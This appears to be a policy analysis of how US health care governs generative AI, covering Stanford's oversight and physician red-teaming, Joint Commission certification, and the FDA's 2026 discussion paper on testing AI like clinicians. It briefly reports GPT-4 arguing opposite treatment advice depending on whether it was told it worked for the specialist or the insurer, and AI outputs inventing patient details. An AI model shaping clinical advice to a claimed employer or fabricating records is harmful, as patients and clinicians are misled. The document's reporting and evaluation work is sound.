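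Stanford Health Care has put its principles into practice. Stanford Health Policy's *Mello Addresses US House Panel on Advancing AI in Health Care* describes testimony from the law professor Michelle Mello, who belongs to a group of data scientists, physicians and ethicists that helps govern AI at Stanford Health Care. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* outlines a process that covers each tool's whole life, including monitoring after launch. Stanford also runs secure copies of several language models, so staff can enter patient records without sending them to a public chatbot. Daneshjou's team at Stanford held a red-teaming event where 80 physicians, computer scientists and engineers wrote realistic requests and graded the models' answers for bias, hallucinations and privacy problems. They then published the questions for others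 to use.

The third approach comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a private consortium. In September 2025 they issued joint guidelines, which Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen discusses in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* Under the guidelines, hospitals should tell patients when AI directly affects their care and, where relevant, ask for consent. They should also keep testing each tool for errors and bias, more often where the risk to patients is higher. Cohen found some of this more demanding than he expected. Hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously because they depend on accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, but the commission had not made the guidelines a condition of accreditation.

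A voluntary AI certification followed in 2026. Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. According to Hughes (2026) in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first to earn it in August, having refined its AI governance for years. One early certificate doesn't prove much, but this one went to the kind of organisation that needed the least help.

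Of these efforts, Lee clearly endorsed the code of conduct, which he called "tremendously important work". He was praising colleagues, as he has worked with both Adams and Ravitsky through the academy. He also said that Daneshjou's advice on red-teaming had proved important in practice, but that is not an endorsement of Stanford's review process. He took no position on certification in the series, which ended before the Joint Commission's guidelines came out.

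A hospital that oversees its own AI may also write the AI's instructions, and it has financial reasons to want particular answers. After Lee had a growth removed from his cheek, a human scribe wrote that it had kept him from wearing a COVID mask safely. Nobody had discussed this in the exam room, but it allowed the clinic to claim full reimbursement. Lee strongly suspected that an AI scribe would not have done it. Kohane replied that it wouldn't "today," but that most hospitals are losing money and will want software that helps them bill. Kohane had asked GPT-4 whether a somewhat short boy should get growth hormone. It argued for treatment when he told it that it was the boy's specialist, and against treatment when he told it that it worked for the insurer.

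People at large health systems told Cohen that vetting one complex algorithm and how a hospital will use it can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could never pay that, even if they wanted to. Cohen would prefer that hospitals share the work, since much of what one learns would be useful to others. The Biden administration had planned for private "assurance labs" to do some of this vetting, but the Trump administration signalled that it disliked the approach.

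Mello makes a similar point in Duff-Brown (2026), in *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*. Choosing tools well and monitoring them is "expensive and tricky", and she finds it hard to imagine every hospital doing it unless the law requires it. She expects AI companies to answer that their products will pay for their own oversight, and thinks some probably will. But she doesn't think anyone can justify letting hospitals run AI tools with "very little vetting and no oversight" without regulatory consequences. Her criticism is of hospitals rather than models, which fits Lee's view that the rules should apply to people. Lee, however, had said that decisions about appropriate use were not a matter for regulators, and that advice looks weakest for small hospitals that can't afford a review committee.

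## The FDA's 2026 proposal to assess AI like clinicians, and the replies

In August 2026, three years after Lee asked how anyone could validate a "brain in a box", the FDA suggested testing generative AI roughly as the medical profession tests doctors. It presented the idea only for comment, after two years of public discussion about whether the existing device rules were adequate.

### The lead-up, 2024 to 2026

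In October 2024 three FDA officials, Haider Warraich, Troy Tazbaz and Commissioner Robert Califf, argued in JAMA that medical AI needs repeated monitoring where people use it. The agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting the next month, on generative AI. Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at Mass General Brigham, made a practical argument for local checks, according to MedTech Dive. His hospitals had 2,000 scanners, "and none of them are the same", so he thought it unrealistic to expect one device to work on all of them. He was describing older, fixed AI, but thought validation was especially necessary for generative AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) asked the FDA to require ongoing validation.

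AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, told the FDA that outside quality assurance labs might duplicate the agency's work and misjudge products they didn't understand, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, criticised the agency's decision-support policy in February 2025, and the FDA loosened it in January 2026.

By August 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but few were generative. In September MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way", which may be slightly too strong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface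 to a fixed protocol. If so, the FDA could clear it through the existing route because the language model was not making the medical decision.

### What kind of document it is

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August, is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft or final guidance, and it does not change policy. The FDA declined to address whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and formal policy could now be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through decisions on individual products,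 and it could do so again.

The FDA states that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", so the paper covers only products that already meet the device definition. Covington points out that the paper does not help a developer find out whether a particular function meets that definition.

### The two-axis risk framework

The FDA would rate each function by what the software does and by the harm a wrong output could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

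1. The software gives information without directing anyone to act. An example is a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
2. It gives information that does direct someone to act, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a health professional's supervision. Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.
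4. It takes such actions entirely on its own.

The second axis runs from limited to severe harm. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high, even though the software is only giving information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

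In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares this with the ISO standard that device makers already use, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, harm becomes more likely as the software becomes more independent, because people oversee it less. That is sensible as long as the supervising doctor actually checks. But in the mammography experiment, experienced radiologists followed a misleading AI, so supervision may not always lower the risk by much.

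The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the answer less directive.

The FDA is also considering a higher rating for tools that patients use, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. It raises the same question about tools that generalists use in a specialist's field, and about software that measures or processes signals, since users often can't check the result. For tools that decide when someone needs more care, it would count recommending too much care as an error, as well as too little. Software that sends everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would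 frighten people and waste resources.

Covington notes two large gaps. The FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would want at each point on the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Where the three tasks would go

If a company sold one medical product that did all three tasks from Lee's book, the FDA's examples would be enough to place each task roughly.

The letter to Meg's insurer probably doesn't belong on the grid, because administrative software isn't a device. But Crowell & Moring advises companies to look again at administrative tools that "also generate clinical content", and a letter that gives a patient an invented history of anorexia contains such content. The summary of her appointment may also fall outside device law. If the FDA treated it as a device function, it would be at the informational end of the first axis. It is harder to place on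 the second, because an invented body mass index could change how a doctor treats a patient with a suspected eating disorder.

The suggested diagnosis of appendicitis would rank high for harm because delay can be dangerous. Its position on the other axis depends on the wording. A list of possible causes is information, while "she needs a surgeon now" directs action. If the software entered appendicitis in the record as the diagnosis, it would be taking action.

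One conversation could pass through all of these in a few messages, so the FDA is considering whether to assess conversational products over realistic exchanges, including ones that begin with general information and drift towards instructions. That suits a chatbot much better than assessing each function separately, but only if a company offers the chatbot for a medical purpose.

### Competency-based assessment

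Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA accepts that methods built for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs "may not be appropriate" for generative AI. Lee made a stronger version of this point about GPT-4. The FDA proposes to stop trying to test every input. Medical schools similarly test students on a sample of skills, not on every patient they might meet, and experienced doctors then supervise the graduates.

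The paper cites several similar earlier proposals, including the one by Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal that Laura Adams had raised on Lee's podcast.

The first stage of the FDA's version is benchmarking, meaning tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, from which the FDA would choose according to the product's use and risk:

- Safety: the software recognises an emergency and escalates it, stays within its scope even when a user tries to manipulate it, and admits uncertainty. Refusing too much is also a failure.
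- Clinical proficiency: it knows current guidelines and drug interactions, asks follow-up questions before settling on a diagnosis, calculates correctly, and communicates in a way the user understands.
- Generalizability: it holds up when testers repeat or rephrase a question, and it works for people of different backgrounds, dialects and levels of literacy.
- Agentic competence: it plans safely, notices when a tool has failed, and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

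The FDA's proposed tests address several of Lee's complaints about GPT-4. The calculation tests look for implausible values, which might have caught Meg's body mass index, and repeated runs measure how much the answers vary. The tests also partly address Ashley Llorens's objection that exams take ordinary human abilities for granted. Medical exams don't check whether a cleverly worded request can make students abandon their role, but the FDA would test software for this. However, testers can only look for the inhuman failures they have thought of.

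The maker would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. Markers, including any language model used as one, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses, such as test questions that leaked into a model's training data. The FDA is therefore asking whether independent organisations could maintain the datasets and run some of the tests.

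The second stage, clinical confirmation, is closer to supervised practice. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour. A maker could run the product on real patients' past records, or on live cases with its output hidden from the people giving care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. It could also test the product with actors playing patients, or have clinicians judge its work on real cases. The most rigorous method is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, but the FDA does not expect one for every product.

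To judge whether a product is good enough, the FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The agency might test the product alone or together with a doctor, depending on the intended use, and the choice could matter a lot. In the study that Sébastien Bubeck described to Lee, doctors using ChatGPT did worse than ChatGPT alone, so testing only the software would have overstated what patients got from it.

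Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her better criticism is that pass marks should follow from a product's design requirements, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write those for a product whose outputs vary.

In both stages, the FDA would test the finished product that users see, not the foundation model by itself. The main difference from Lee's brain-in-the-box thought experiment is that the FDA would ask a company what job the AI will do and examine it for that job.

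### Monitoring, model updates and agents

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for closer monitoring once a product is in use. Makers might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of the monitoring, though someone would have to evaluate them too.

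Innolitics argues strongly for this trade, noting that a premarket study measures one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for doing less premarket study, because early patients would bear the extra uncertainty while companies like Innolitics' clients would save money. Lenz adds that FDA guidance already allows a similar trade for some devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, while the premarket ones seem to fit existing processes.

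Monitoring also has to account for changes that the maker didn't choose. If a company builds its product on another developer's foundation model, an update to that model can suddenly change the product. The maker could repeat the original tests and compare the scores. The FDA also mentions predetermined change control plans, the kind of advance agreement on updates that Nicholson Price described in 2023. Hall Render doubts that makers could specify changes to a foundation model fully enough for such a plan.

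The FDA suggests voluntary "master files" to help it learn more about the models. A developer such as OpenAI could give the agency confidential information about a model's training data, known failures and update policy, and companies building on the model could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It could address Isaac Kohane's complaint that GPT-4's medical sources are secret, but only for the FDA's reviewers. The agency also asks what would persuade developers to take part.

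The FDA considers agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps with outside tools, separately. Many agents that coordinate care or write documentation would not be medical devices, but an agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action could be. The FDA proposes no special rules for agents yet and asks whether they need extra tests or oversight.

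### The replies

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA called for "risk-based oversight" that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, which is close to the FDA's approach. The AMA is more particular about what AI should be called. Its release *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. An assessment modelled on doctors' exams could blur that distinction, even if the FDA never uses the word "licence".

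Other groups representing hospitals and doctors focused on who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because, they say, the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, was more critical of the testing plan in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two axes as a way to think about risk but doesn't want them to become, in effect, a new classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risk, and it asks for worked examples.

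The Chamber also wants tests of specific tasks under a defined intended use, rather than of "competency", so that a pass doesn't imply "human-like or generalized competence". Lee and Llorens had much the same worry about exams. But the Chamber's examples of tasks include gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when a case needs escalating, which overlap heavily with the FDA's benchmark elements. The FDA also ties its tests to intended use, so much of this disagreement is about the word "competency". The rest is about general claims, since companies and regulators can conclude less from a narrow test.

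Some lawyers raised the more basic question of whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. They also expect confusion among regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, but software that diagnoses and prescribes by itself looks like both a doctor and a product. The FDA didn't address its authority in the paper, so lawyers will raise these doubts again if it turns any of the proposal into rules.

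### Lee, the FDA and the medical groups compared

Lee's side of this comparison comes from what he said between 2023 and August 2025, a year before the paper.

| Question | Lee | FDA paper | AMA and provider groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the device category still work? | Not for GPT-4, though a validated "AI MD" might become a new kind of device | Yes, for products that meet the existing definition | They want FDA oversight, which the AMA would base on risk |
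| What should happen before use? | Research into a way of validating the model; until then, the profession decides on appropriate uses | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation of the finished product | Provider groups want makers to answer for safety and performance |
| Who monitors it? | Users, by reviewing every output | Mainly the manufacturer, perhaps with help from clinicians, hospitals and insurers | The AMA asked the FDA in 2024 to require ongoing validation |
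| Who answers for mistakes? | Users, under professional rules | Makers must show that the product is safe; legal liability stays open | Developers, say provider groups; the AMA would divide responsibility |

The sharpest disagreement is over who should be responsible for mistakes. Lee wanted the rules to fall on the people using GPT-4, while groups representing many of those people want them to fall on the developer. The AMA's position is more moderate. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, which determine who pays for a claim. In 2025 the AMA had said it wanted to limit physicians' liability for AI errors.

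Doctors have an obvious interest in this answer, just as Microsoft has in the opposite one. Dividing responsibility still seems right, because different people can catch different mistakes. A maker can find a pattern of wrong doses across thousands of cases that a single doctor probably couldn't. If the model invents a patient's weight, the doctor who saw her is the one who can tell.

Monitoring may prove harder to agree on than the table suggests. When the FDA asked earlier about measuring how AI devices perform in use, AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association asked the agency in a letter to minimise the burden on users. Both preferred a risk-based approach. But if the FDA is going to allow less certain products onto the market because they will be closely monitored, someone has to be willing to monitor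 them.

Lee proposed no rule for patients' own use of AI, while the FDA may rate patient-facing functions as riskier. The Chamber objects to doing so automatically, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that tells a patient to change a medication today. That distinction is fair, and the FDA can already make it using its two axes. Neither the FDA's approach nor the Chamber's would cover a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about the same medication, unless the FDA decided that the chatbot was a device.
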